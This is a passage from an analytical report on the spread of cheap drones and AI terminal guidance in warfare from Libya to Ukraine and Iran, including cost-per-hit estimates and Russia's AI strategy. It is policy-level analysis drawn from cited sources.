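The timing also makes it seem unlikely that the Kargu-2 played a large role in the campaign. The panel lists its transfer as identified on 27 May 2020, roughly a week before Haftar's forces left the Tripoli area, though the munitions may have arrived earlier. The panel based its description of the fighting on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analyses and social media. Covid restrictions limited its travel, and Turkey did not answer its questions about arms supplies in any detail. The panel is a serious source for the claim that Turkish weapons changed the war, but it provides little support for the claim that a machine chose to kill someone.

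### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

In the autumn of 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenia for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh, which Armenian forces had held since the 1990s, and recaptured much of the lost territory. Azerbaijan used Turkish TB2s and Israeli loitering munitions against air defences, armour and trucks, and its defence ministry regularly published videos of the strikes. The videos are good evidence that the drones hit many targets, but they are less useful for estimating how often drones missed, how many Armenia shot down, or how much the artillery and infantry contributed.

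Many observers nonetheless credited the drones with the victory. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) cite some of these verdicts, including "magic bullet" and a German defence institute's warning that Germany's forces would hardly have stood a chance against such an opponent. Calcara and colleagues reject these verdicts and explain the outcome by air defences, electronic warfare and the skill of the troops. Azerbaijan was also the larger and richer country, which makes it hard to isolate the drones' effect.

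### Cost and organisational change

In his adoption-capacity theory, Horowitz tries to predict how fast a military innovation will spread, based on its financial and organisational demands. The financial side includes the unit price of the hardware and whether the technology has a civilian market. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he contrasts stealth aircraft, which only armed forces want, with railways. Merchants built railways all over Europe for their own reasons, so no army gained a lasting lead from them. The organisational side is how much an innovation changes what a force sees as its main task, and whether it threatens people with high status, such as fighter pilots.

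Britain's navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used it mainly to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy them and failed. An invention can therefore spread slowly even when it is well known and several states can afford it.

A quadcopter requires little money and little organisational change. Consumer sales fund its development, and Islamic State had no air force whose pilots might object. The group's use of drones also fits Horowitz's view that younger organisations adopt new things more easily. The theory explains why militants had drones at Hmeimim, but not why their attack failed, which depended on the defenders. TB2s are far more expensive, so one would expect states to buy them and most militias to go without. The Libyan government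 also needed Turkish advisers before its drones achieved much, as the organisational half of the theory would suggest.

Adoption-capacity theory therefore explains possession in all four cases. It explains effective use less reliably, partly because organisational capacity is hard to measure in advance. Horowitz concedes a version of this problem in his discussion of military culture, where he says that often the only way to learn whether an organisation could adopt a technology is to watch it try.

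Horowitz's 2018 article applies the theory to AI in two scenarios. If militaries can use algorithms close to civilian ones, AI will spread quickly and the first country to use it will gain little lasting advantage. If the best military uses come from secret defence research, or training requires more computing power than most countries can afford, the leaders will keep their lead longer. Both scenarios can be right for different kinds of AI. Horowitz also points out that running a trained algorithm takes much less computing power than training it, and that an autonomous version of the American Reaper drone would look the same from the outside as the piloted one. So states and groups that already have ordinary drones may need only software, and perhaps a small processor, to add AI later.

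### Industry, infrastructure and air defence

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli were more sceptical in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), published nine months before Islamic State's first drone killing. They questioned the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily in a globalised economy, and judged fears about the spread of drone warfare "significantly exaggerated". They argued that a country has to design and produce capable aircraft, and also needs the organisation and infrastructure to use them. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they stress the cost of this support and the experience needed to coordinate many advanced systems.

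They also addressed the claim that commercial components make drones easy to produce. According to a talk summary from SIWPS, a war-studies institute at Columbia University, they argued that effectiveness still depends on a complex industrial ecosystem. *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), a follow-up to their article, adds that rifle shots and off-the-shelf software can defeat the then-current generation of drones.

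Mosul is the hardest case for Gilli and Gilli. For several months Islamic State flew drones there repeatedly, in numbers and with some effect, even though its opponents had plenty of rifles. It did not need its own electronics industry because it could buy what other countries' industries made. Gilli and Gilli could fairly reply that they were writing about the balance of power between states, which a few dozen deaths at most did not change, and that Islamic State lost the war.

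If the ministry's account of 5 January is true, jamming and air defences stopped all 13 drones at Hmeimim, which fits Gilli and Gilli's argument better. Libya supports them on the need for infrastructure, because the TB2s were easy targets until a competent military added jammers, radar and planners. But Turkey supplied all of this within a few months. Azerbaijan likewise bought foreign drones instead of developing an industry first. Gilli and Gilli were largely right that effective use takes much more than an aircraft, but they seem to have underestimated how quickly a smaller state can buy or borrow the rest. Their argument also does little to predict who will merely possess drones.

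Calcara and colleagues concluded that drones do not favour the attacker, help weak armed forces catch up with strong ones, or make close combat unnecessary. They argue that air warfare since at least the 1960s has been a contest between hiding and finding, in which anything that radar can detect is likely to be shot down. Drones face the same contest, so they need jamming, support from other weapons and trained crews. Andrea and Mauro Gilli are among the five co-authors, so the article is not an independent check on their earlier work.

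Libya is the best evidence for this view, because the same type of drone failed in 2019 and succeeded in 2020, after Turkey countered the other side's air defences. Other things also changed, including the quality of planning, and the advantage was temporary. According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, fighter aircraft and Pantsirs operated by Russian private military companies arrived on Haftar's side in May 2020, and the war settled into another stand-off. Nagorno-Karabakh is also compatible with the argument, but it is a weak test because Azerbaijan had so many advantages.

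Calcara and colleagues restrict their claims to medium-altitude, long-endurance drones weighing more than 600 kilograms at take-off. They studied how effectively states can use aircraft like the TB2. They did not try to predict who would possess drones, and they did not test quadcopters, the home-made drones at Hmeimim or the Kargu-2. A militia can replace a lost quadcopter by ordering another, which is much easier than replacing an expensive aircraft like the TB2. Evidence that air defences can shoot drones down therefore does not establish that small, cheap drones will fail. The war in Ukraine later tested this on a much larger scale.

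### Counting users and counting attacks

There is no agreed worldwide count of the states and armed groups that use armed drones. Totals depend on whether they include surveillance aircraft, one-off attacks and groups that share equipment. In 2016 people were already worried about a figure of more than 80 countries, but a follow-up article in The Diplomat objected that not all of these countries had both advanced drones and the organisation to use them. A longer list of users in 2025 or 2026 would face the same objection, because it would also measure possession rather than effective use.

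The number of attacks over time is a better guide to effective use. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) gives figures for drone attacks by Mexican cartels, citing a 2025 CSIS study.

| Period | Cartel drone attacks in Mexico |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 107 |
| 2022 | 233 |
| First half of 2023 | 260 |

Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, and the figures don't show how many attacks caused harm. Still, criminal groups without a state sponsor went from a handful of attacks to more than one a day in about three years. The steepest relative increase came in 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made small attack drones widely known. Journalists later reported that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones. Kempkey and colleagues note that the growth in attacks predates those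 reports, and that only human skill has spread this way so far, with no sign yet of AI expertise.

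## How war turned commercial parts into mass weapons, 2022–2026

### Camera drones, FPV drones and jamming

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies used small commercial drones mostly for observation. The usual model was the DJI Mavic, a folding Chinese quadcopter made for hobbyists and photographers. With a Mavic, a soldier could watch a road or tell a gun crew where its shells were landing, work that had previously required a military drone or an observer close to the enemy. CSIS reports that Ukrainian troops call it the "iPhone of drones" because it steadies itself in the air and takes little skill to fly.

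FPV drones are much harder to fly but cheap enough to lose. Volunteers and small workshops in Ukraine began assembling them from off-the-shelf parts, and by 2023 both sides were flying large numbers of them into vehicles and trenches. The drones can do some of the tasks of artillery shells and anti-tank missiles, both of which Ukraine was short of. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and a co-author (2025) write that Ukraine turned to drones largely to make up for its shortages of conventional weapons and soldiers.

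CNAS (2024) found that crews on both sides flew their drones in stacks rather than swarms. Several operators in a stack fly drones with different jobs and coordinate over radio, commercial messaging services or battlefield software, whereas the drones in a swarm would coordinate themselves. A stack needs no AI, and most small drones had none at this stage.

An FPV drone depends on a radio link that carries the camera picture to the pilot and the steering commands back. Jamming drowns this link in noise. By the end of 2022 Russia had jammers along the front, and in 2023 RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, mostly to jamming. Bondar describes portable Russian jammers that protect a tank or a gun out to a few hundred metres, cutting the link during the drone's final approach, and larger ones that disrupt radio over much wider areas. Ukraine's own jammers also frequently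 interfered with its drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded its Unmanned Systems Forces.

Drones designed to military requirements did not always perform better. The American company Skydio had designed its X2 to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which were based on wars like those in Iraq and Afghanistan, where opponents did little jamming. The X2 used fixed frequencies, so Russian jammers easily cut its link, and it got a bad reputation among Ukrainian troops. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement that could resist jamming.

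### Fibre-optic cable and terminal guidance

In 2024 Russian units began to fly FPV drones that unreel a thin glass fibre behind them, and Ukrainian units followed. The picture and the commands travel through the fibre, so there is no radio link to jam. However, the spool adds weight, the length of the fibre limits the drone's range, and the fibre can snag or break. The technique involves no AI, and anti-tank missiles already trailed guidance wires during the Cold War.

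Terminal guidance was another answer to jamming. Once the pilot has marked a target on the screen, the drone needs no link, so a jammer that covers only the last few hundred metres has no signal to block. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for this at $50 to $100 and told Bondar that dozens of drone makers were fitting it.

Russia responded with longer-range jammers, which can cut the link before the pilot finds a target, and with smokescreens, which hide the target from the camera. Such changes now come so fast that an improvement can be out of date within three weeks.

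Jamming explains the demand for on-board AI better than any national AI strategy does. Bondar writes that Ukraine and its arms industry moved towards autonomy without a formal strategy, under pressure from the enemy, the market and foreign export controls. When she wrote, Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. Armies also put drones on fibre-optic cables, which they would have had little reason to do if they wanted AI for its own sake. They wanted drones that kept working under jamming, and they used whichever method was available.

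Terminal guidance also helps with problems other than jamming. Hills and buildings block radio signals, and the picture can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a moving truck hard to hit. Manual flying takes a lot of practice, and Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia. Some demand for terminal guidance would probably have existed without jamming, but it would have been less urgent.

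Long-range drones went through a similar change. Ukrainian drones that attack targets deep inside Russia have to cross a belt of electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Some carry computers that compare the ground below with stored maps when satellite navigation fails. But when Bondar wrote, even the Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, relied on a human operator for most of its final approach. Russia has also put AI into some of its drones.

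### Output and share of the damage

Ukraine built roughly 2 million drones in 2024, of which more than 1.5 million were FPV drones. By June 2026 it was making about 4 million drones a year, according to Scharre (2026), a researcher at CNAS. An ordinary FPV drone cost a few hundred dollars in 2025 and 2026. At $500 each, 4 million drones would cost $2 billion, about the price of 25 American F-35 fighters at $80 million each. The actual cost is higher because some of the drones are much larger.

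Schmidt and his co-author credit Ukrainian drones with 90% of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles and 80% of Russian casualties. These figures need some caution because Schmidt invests in companies that supply drones to Ukraine, as he discloses in the article. Drones also film their own strikes, while mines and shells usually leave no record, so a tank stopped by a mine and finished off by a drone may well count as a drone kill.

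A study by RAND, an American research institute, found that mass in the Ukraine war, meaning firepower in large quantities, had come primarily from artillery. The two claims may describe different periods, since drones were scarce in 2022 and plentiful by 2025. They also concern different effects. Artillery can force soldiers to take cover and stop an attack without killing many of them, and a casualty count does not include those effects.

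### Published hit rates

The best-known figures on how much AI improves drones' hit rates come from Bondar's CSIS study of March 2025. She reports that drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets around 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for drones that a pilot steers all the way. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on the day the study was published that AI had raised the odds of a hit "three- or four-fold".

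Like much of Bondar's evidence, these numbers come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. She writes that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed that the numbers were correct. Their agreement is stronger evidence than one company's marketing, but weaker than a trial. She does not say how many flights the figures cover or whether the two kinds of drone faced similar jamming, weather and targets. Some of the officers may have been repeating what manufacturers had told them.

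The figures also don't fit together well. Going from 10–20% to 70–80% is an increase of three and a half to eight times, so "three to four times" is right only if piloted drones succeed about 20% of the time, the top of their range. Frontline operators told Bondar that most small FPV missions succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. If so, much of the software's apparent benefit comes from making up for the limits of an average pilot.

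The hit rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. A drone can fail because it crashes on the way, loses its link early or never finds a target, and terminal guidance cannot prevent most of these failures. Suppose 40% of drones get far enough for the pilot to mark a target, and 75% of those hit it. The software's hit rate is then 75% counted from marking, but 30% counted from launch. If the published rate for assisted drones is counted from marking and the rate for piloted drones is counted from launch, the comparison is unfair. Bondar does not specify which starting point she uses.

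What counts as a hit also varies. Bondar writes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", so they will probably hit a tank but not necessarily its weak point. Only about one Ukrainian drone in 200 had AI in 2024, so commanders may have given those with AI to their better units or saved them for easier targets.

Some improvement is likely, because the software removes known causes of failure and people in separate organisations reported a benefit. The size of the improvement is much less certain.

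### Cost per hit

If a drone costs *c* and hits with probability *p*, a unit needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit, so each hit costs an average of *c*/*p*. The prices below are only illustrations, with $100 added for software and the hardware it needs.

| Drone | Price | Hit probability | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted, average crew | $500 | 15% | 6.7 | about $3,300 |
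| Piloted, skilled crew | $500 | 40% | 2.5 | $1,250 |
| Software-assisted, published rate | $600 | 70% | 1.4 | about $860 |
| Software-assisted, if the true rate is 30% | $600 | 30% | 3.3 | $2,000 |

At the published hit rate, the software cuts the cost of a hit by almost three-quarters. This roughly matches Bondar's finding that units with assisted drones often need one or two per target instead of eight or nine. If the true hit rate is 30%, the saving for an average crew falls to 40%, which is still large for a $100 part. The part adds a fifth to the drone's cost, so it pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by a fifth, from 15% to 18%.

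For a skilled crew, whether the software saves money depends much more on the true hit rate. At 70% it still does, but at 30% a hit costs $2,000, compared with $1,250 without the software. The 30% case pessimistically assumes that a skilled crew would do no better with the software than an unskilled one. The case for terminal guidance is therefore strongest for an army with many drones and few experienced pilots. Ukraine has been in that position for much of the war, and most armed groups would be too.

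The formula leaves out how much damage a hit does. If assisted drones hit less vulnerable spots, their advantage shrinks. At the published rate, they save money as long as each hit does more than about a quarter of the damage of a piloted hit. At a rate of 30%, that threshold rises to 60%. The formula also leaves out the risk to crews. A unit that needs fewer flights exposes its people less often, which may matter more to Ukraine than the money.

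### The Shahed-136 and its copies

Ordinary FPV drones have too little range to hit a power station or an air base far behind the front. The cheap weapon that spread for these longer strikes was the Shahed-136, an Iranian one-way attack drone with a propeller, a small petrol engine and many commercial electronic parts. Its estimated price ranges from $20,000 to $50,000. It is slower than a cruise missile and was originally built to fly to fixed coordinates, which requires automation but not AI.

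Russia began firing Iranian Shahed-136 drones at Ukraine in September 2022, under the name Geran-2. Iran also sold Russia the know-how to build them, and in 2023 Russia started production at a plant in Tatarstan with Iranian help. Scharre writes that Iran sent thousands of drones to Russia, and that Russia has since made tens of thousands itself. Kempkey and colleagues see deals like the sale of know-how as part of a wider exchange of military knowledge between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

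The United States had no such help. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Uses Shahed-Class Strike Drone in First Combat Deployment*, American engineers first studied recovered Iranian drones to improve defences against them. That work led to the FLM-136, a practice target for air-defence crews, made by the Arizona company SpektreWorks. The company then developed an attack version called LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System).

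In December 2025 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced Task Force Scorpion Strike, a unit that would use the LUCAS one-way attack drone. Small Wars Journal's *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025) put the price of each drone at $35,000. The task force first used them in combat on 28 February 2026, the opening day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, as Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* (2026) reported. Central Command described them as "modeled after Iran's Shahed drones". Iran responded with its own Shaheds, including a barrage at the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain, according to Small Wars Journal's *Shahed vs Clone* (2026).

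The United States first used its copy of the Shahed in combat about three and a half years after Russia first used the original in Ukraine, but the task force made its first attack less than three months after it was announced. Most of the delay was probably not technical. Inside Unmanned Systems describes American interest in this kind of weapon as limited until recently, and the task force reportedly had only about two dozen people. This fits Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, described earlier. The United States could always afford such a drone, but its air force and navy had built themselves around far more capable aircraft and missiles.

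SpektreWorks mainly copied the Shahed-136's shape and the idea of a long-range weapon cheap enough to fire in quantity. It is less clear how LUCAS compares with the original. FlightGlobal calls it more capable than the Shahed-136, while Inside Unmanned Systems gives the FLM-136 a shorter range and smaller payload than the Shahed. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* notes that SpektreWorks has not published detailed specifications for LUCAS and says it is most likely just an armed FLM-136. Both descriptions could be right if LUCAS has better software and communications but carries less over a shorter distance. DroneXL (2026) credits it with "autonomous AI flight controls and swarm coordination", but Central Command's statement about the first strikes mentions neither.

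The American copy differs little in price from the Shahed, since $35,000 is the midpoint of the estimates for the Shahed. Iran, a heavily sanctioned country, developed a weapon that two much stronger military powers then adopted. This is strong evidence that such weapons spread fast, but weaker evidence of a race between the great powers, because the Americans were copying Iran and intended to use the drones against it.

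### Interceptors and the cost of defence

In September 2025, about five months before the war with Iran, *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) warned that cheap drones would probably be an unavoidable threat to American forces in any future conflict. When the war began, the United States had no low-cost drone defences in the field, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. American and Gulf forces fired Patriot missiles costing $3.4 million each and THAAD missiles costing $12.7 million each at drones costing about $35,000.

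Iran launched more than 4,400 drones in 39 days, Scharre writes in an essay for CNAS (2026). If each cost between $20,000 and $50,000, the drones cost Iran $88 million to $220 million in total, the price of 26 to 65 Patriot missiles.

That comparison makes the defender look worse off than it was, because it leaves out the damage the drone could do if it got through, and $3.4 million is not much to pay for saving a refinery or a barracks full of soldiers. Running out of missiles is a bigger problem than overspending. Factories make Patriot missiles slowly, and every one fired at a drone is unavailable against a ballistic missile, which cheaper defences generally cannot stop.

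Ukraine had already found a cheaper method, sending small interceptor drones to ram or blow up the incoming ones. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the cheapest interceptors at about $1,000, and Al Majalla's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* puts Ukraine's Sting at about $2,000. Even if it takes three Stings to bring down one Shahed, the defender spends about $6,000 to destroy a drone that costs at least $20,000. During the war with Iran, Gulf states signed agreements with Ukraine for interceptors and advice.

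The Council on Foreign Relations credits this technology with allowing Ukraine to shoot down more than 90% of the Shaheds that Russia fires. The figure presumably comes from Ukraine's own forces, and guns, missiles and jamming must account for part of it. If it is about right, the cost per hit now puts the attacker at a disadvantage. Each hit costs $70,000 when half of all Shaheds get through, $350,000 when one in ten does, and $700,000 when one in twenty does. Russia can evidently afford this, since it keeps firing them, but at those rates the Shahed is no longer an especially cheap way to hit a target.

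### Is cheap mass decisive?

Writing about the Iran war, the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that American reliance on costly crewed platforms such as tanks, bombers and surface ships is "becoming an anachronism". Horowitz and Kahn make a milder claim in the Council's *First Ukraine, Now Iran*. They expect cheap, accurate weapons in large numbers, which they call "precise mass", to become a regular feature of war. Al Majalla quotes Horowitz comparing precise mass to machine guns and tanks. Armies needed machine guns after 1914, but they also kept buying artillery.

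The most developed argument for mass comes from RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), which examines, among other things, whether AI favours quantity over quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the study's central example, a model in which 950 cheaper, simpler drones defeat 300 autonomous fighters that are each nine times as lethal.

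The model is Lanchester's square law, which dates from the First World War. It assumes each side loses aircraft at a rate proportional to the number of enemy aircraft shooting at it, multiplied by the lethality of each one. A side's fighting strength is the lethality of each of its aircraft times the square of their number. Here the fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have 1 × 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 aircraft left.

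The fighters would win if they were slightly more than ten times as lethal, rather than nine. Burdette and colleagues take the nine-to-one ratio from the German Me 262 jet of 1945, which had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. They suggest that no side is likely to do much better against a capable opponent, but one aircraft from one war is weak evidence for that limit.

The square law also assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy. If the fight breaks up into separate duels, the number of aircraft on each side is no longer squared, and the fighters win by 2,700 to 950. Range, sensors and communications determine which assumption is more accurate, and an opponent would try hard to jam the communications.

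AI could make air power cheaper by replacing pilots. An aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit, life support or training flights, and can be stored for years like a missile. The RAND researchers estimate that a Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would, so 950 of the robotic fighters would cost as much as 202 J-20s. But the robotic fighters are still jets, and far more expensive than small drones. If a J-20 costs about $80 million, like an F-35, each robotic fighter would cost about $17 million, as much as 34,000 FPV drones at $500 each. The RAND argument is about what a rich country should buy, and offers little evidence about what a militia could do with motors and cameras from the internet.

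Burdette and colleagues recommend that the US military look for ways to use mass, along with deception, delegated command and resilience against cyberattacks, but they do not call for giving up sophisticated aircraft. RAND's study of the war in Ukraine similarly suggests that large numbers of drones could provide an "additional solution" to problems that previously required long-range precision weapons.

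The Iran war supports the more cautious reading. The Hoover Institution argues that delivering heavy payloads at long range, day after day, still takes aircraft, air bases and carriers. The United States made more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days, or over 300 a day, and LUCAS drones can have carried out only a small part of them. Iran's 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles did not stop this campaign, but according to Scharre, Iranian attacks killed seven American service members, hit several radars, and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft. His totals do not separate drone damage from missile damage.

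Yet the costly weapons did not decide the war either. When Scharre wrote in June, the Iranian government was still in place and controlled the Strait of Hormuz, and he judged that the United States had not achieved its objectives. Cheap weapons helped the weaker side avoid defeat, but they did not bring it victory.

Ukraine's experience is harder to interpret, partly because the country adopted drones when it lacked better weapons. Armin Papperger, head of the German arms company Rheinmetall, dismissed Ukraine's drone innovations in March 2026. An April paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) disputes the view that drones are only a substitute for missing weapons, citing the trouble that Iranian drones caused American and Gulf forces. LUCAS also supports this argument, since the United States had no missing weapon for a Shahed to replace. Still, drones have not let either army in Ukraine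 break through and advance quickly. *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (Laird, 2026) discusses a similar point by Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, who sees limits to how far drones can replace manoeuvre, the movement of forces to gain an advantage.

AEI, a Washington think tank, expects a war between the United States and China to open with stealth aircraft and modern ships and submarines, used on a scale not seen in Ukraine or Iran. But neither side could replace these weapons quickly, and AEI asks how long the opening phase could last before stocks ran out. Cheap weapons might matter most after that, if they have enough range. An FPV drone is of little use across the Taiwan Strait, which is at least 130 kilometres wide.

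Buying the drones is also easier than learning to use them. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, another RAND paper, conclude that the Pentagon would have to change its training, organisation, leadership and culture to use large numbers of expendable drones well. In August, a former army aviator writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that American military AI is still mostly narrow tools that help people process data, and that physical autonomous systems such as drones are likely to be harder to adopt.

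The number of operators is a further limit. Bondar and Mande count three to six people for each FPV strike, so an army would need 3,000 to 6,000 people to make 1,000 strikes at once. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* argues that large numbers of cheap drones become truly usable only when one person can control many of them. When Bondar wrote in 2025, Ukraine had tried this only in small experiments.

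## Russia's AI ambitions against its record, 2019–2026

In 2014 Russian military planners set a goal of making 30% of the country's combat power autonomous by 2025. By 2018 the army was testing an armed uncrewed vehicle in Syria, but the vehicle lost its signal and missed targets, according to *Mutually automated destruction* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Indian Express. In 2025 Russia was launching thousands of drones a month, but people still steered most of them. "Combat power" is hard to measure, but Russia does not seem to have come close to 30%.

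### The revised strategy of 2024

Russia's national AI strategy of October 2019 left its numerical targets for later. Within three weeks, CSET's *Russia's AI Strategy* (2019), a commentary from a Georgetown University research centre, criticised it for having no concrete deadlines, budget or means of enforcement. Putin announced a new edition in November 2023. Interfax's *Putin to endorse AI development strategy shortly* reported that he wanted more research on generative AI and large language models. He also attacked foreign monopoly again, a concern he had raised in 2017 and 2019.

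Putin signed the revision in February 2024. TASS reported that it added about 40 pages of amendments and attributed some of Russia's new difficulties to the restrictions of "unfriendly countries". Unlike the earlier version, it included numbers, which Kateryna Bondar collects in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

| | Starting point | Goal for 2030 | Increase |
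|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 0.073 exaflops | 1 exaflop | 14-fold |
| AI specialists graduating each year | 3,048 | 15,500 | 5-fold |
| Yearly market for AI services | 12 billion roubles | 60 billion roubles | 5-fold |
| Yearly corporate investment in AI | 123 billion roubles | 850 billion roubles | 7-fold |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. One Nvidia H200 performs about a thousandth of that at the low precision common in AI work, so roughly 1,000 of these chips would meet the 2030 goal. If the government meant the higher precision used in scientific computing, it would need about 15,000. The largest American AI companies have more than 15,000 chips in a single data centre.

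The state's contribution was also small. The government planned to spend just over 5 billion roubles (about $55 million) on supporting AI in 2024, according to Interfax's *Russia to spend over 5 bln rubles to support development of AI*. That was less than 1% of what the government hoped companies would invest each year by 2030.

Bondar notes that the strategy names the United States and China as the leading AI powers and does not present Russia as their competitor in frontier research. It concentrates on applying models and algorithms, many of them foreign. Russian officials sometimes state larger ambitions. HSE University's *HSE’S Achievements in AI Presented at AIJ* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko told an audience at AI Journey, the annual Moscow conference of the state bank Sberbank, that Russia had to become a global leader in both creating and applying AI.

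### Putin's statements in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Putin told Russia's Military-Industrial Commission that AI would define the future of weapons, and asked for "protected" Russian-made AI in command systems. In June he ordered officials to orient the next State Armament Programme, a classified ten-year plan, towards AI and other new technology. In November he called for a national headquarters to coordinate AI across regions and industries, and insisted that defence, the security services and public administration use only Russian AI.

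The following February, Putin set up a presidential commission on AI. Its task is to coordinate government bodies, according to TASS's announcement, *Putin establishes presidential commission on AI development*. Its members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB (the domestic security service), economic officials and the technology company Yandex. A draft AI law published in March 2026 exempts defence and security altogether.

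At AI Journey on 26 November 2026, Putin returned to his remark that the leader in AI would rule the world. He said the situation had since changed radically and that owning even the newest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority, according to Interfax's *Президент предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ в России*. To lead, he said, a country also had to reorganise its management, factories and public services around people working with autonomous systems. He proposed a new version of the national strategy, running to 2036.

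He also said that the most advanced models were becoming ever more expensive and might not make a profit, and warned that banks lending to such projects were taking a risk, according to the state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread in All* (2026). He conceded that some countries invest far more than Russia but called Russian specialists fully competitive, RIA Novosti Crimea's *Путин поручил обновить национальную стратегию ИИ* (2026) reported.

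Putin has a motive to say that being ahead in AI matters less than people thought, since Russia has fallen behind, but he may be right. He still wants Russian models. In TASS's *IN BRIEF* he says that Russia is "betting on sovereign foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that Russia controls and that others can build on. His reason was that a foreign supplier could press a "button" and make everything stop working. That is a reason to have a domestic substitute, even if it isn't the best model in the world.

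### Rubicon and the Unmanned Systems Forces

Russia's armed forces began the full-scale war without a structured programme for training drone crews, so volunteers provided the training. One group, Project Archangel, started in 2022 and spread to about 20 Russian cities and occupied parts of Ukraine, where it trained thousands of people.

In August 2024 the defence ministry founded the Rubicon Center for Advanced Unmanned Technologies, partly on Archangel's model. Rubicon is a combat unit and a school, and it took in experienced crews from existing volunteer formations. Its instructors fight at the front and then teach neighbouring units what worked. Ukrainian soldiers reported that Russian tactics changed abruptly and that Rubicon's crews were hunting the antennas, satellite terminals and supply lines that Ukrainian drone units depend on. In December 2024 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov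 announced a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, which the ministry established in 2025 with Rubicon as its leading formation. The branch may get its own academy in 2027.

These organisations mostly train people to fly drones, but because they also test equipment and teach others, they can introduce an AI module much faster than units that do neither. Ordinary training remains poor by comparison, and CSIS reports that some contract soldiers get three weeks in total before they fight.

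The older way of developing weapons has done worse. Kronshtadt, a drone maker that relied heavily on state contracts, had advertised AI-assisted control and drone swarms since 2021. Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down its large Orion drones, and specialists who examined the wreckage found no advanced onboard computer, which AI normally needs. Bondar found no evidence that Kronshtadt's swarms ever reached the front. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

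### The Lancet

The Lancet is a loitering munition made by ZALA Aero, which has ties to the arms maker Kalashnikov and also sells drones for inspecting energy infrastructure. ZALA says its neural networks help the Lancet recognise vehicles and strike their weak points. Two American officials told The New York Times that Russia was building Lancets that can circle and pick their own targets.

The public evidence is mainly interviews and video. One Lancet operator described switching on a feature called "Ira" that takes over during the final approach. Bondar connects it with IRRA, ZALA's civilian software for analysing drone footage. The connection is plausible but depends largely on the similar name. Ukrainian investigators did find an Nvidia module in a ZALA drone, but it was a reconnaissance model, not a Lancet.

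Ukrainian specialists also studied footage of a Lancet attacking a fast naval drone, an attack ZALA had presented as a success for the improved weapon. They thought the flight path looked as if a human pilot had steered the Lancet to the end. Usually, a reconnaissance drone finds a target, people at a ground station select it, and the Lancet receives the coordinates and a picture. The Lancet therefore probably has terminal guidance, but there is no public proof that it chooses targets.

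### The V2U

The V2U is a small attack drone that Russia has used since February 2025. Ukrainian military intelligence said that June that it could search for and select targets by itself. The wreckage contained a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small robotics computer that can run AI models. It also had a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card that let a pilot fly the drone using its camera, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025). Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* said these parts could support autonomous attacks if the models were well trained, but that there was probably "a lot of nuance".

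V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other external link. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". The missing modem is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drones in flight, but they could have been following a stored route to a fixed point. The onboard software is better evidence that they chose targets, because it reportedly includes a program trained to recognise vehicles, infrastructure and people.

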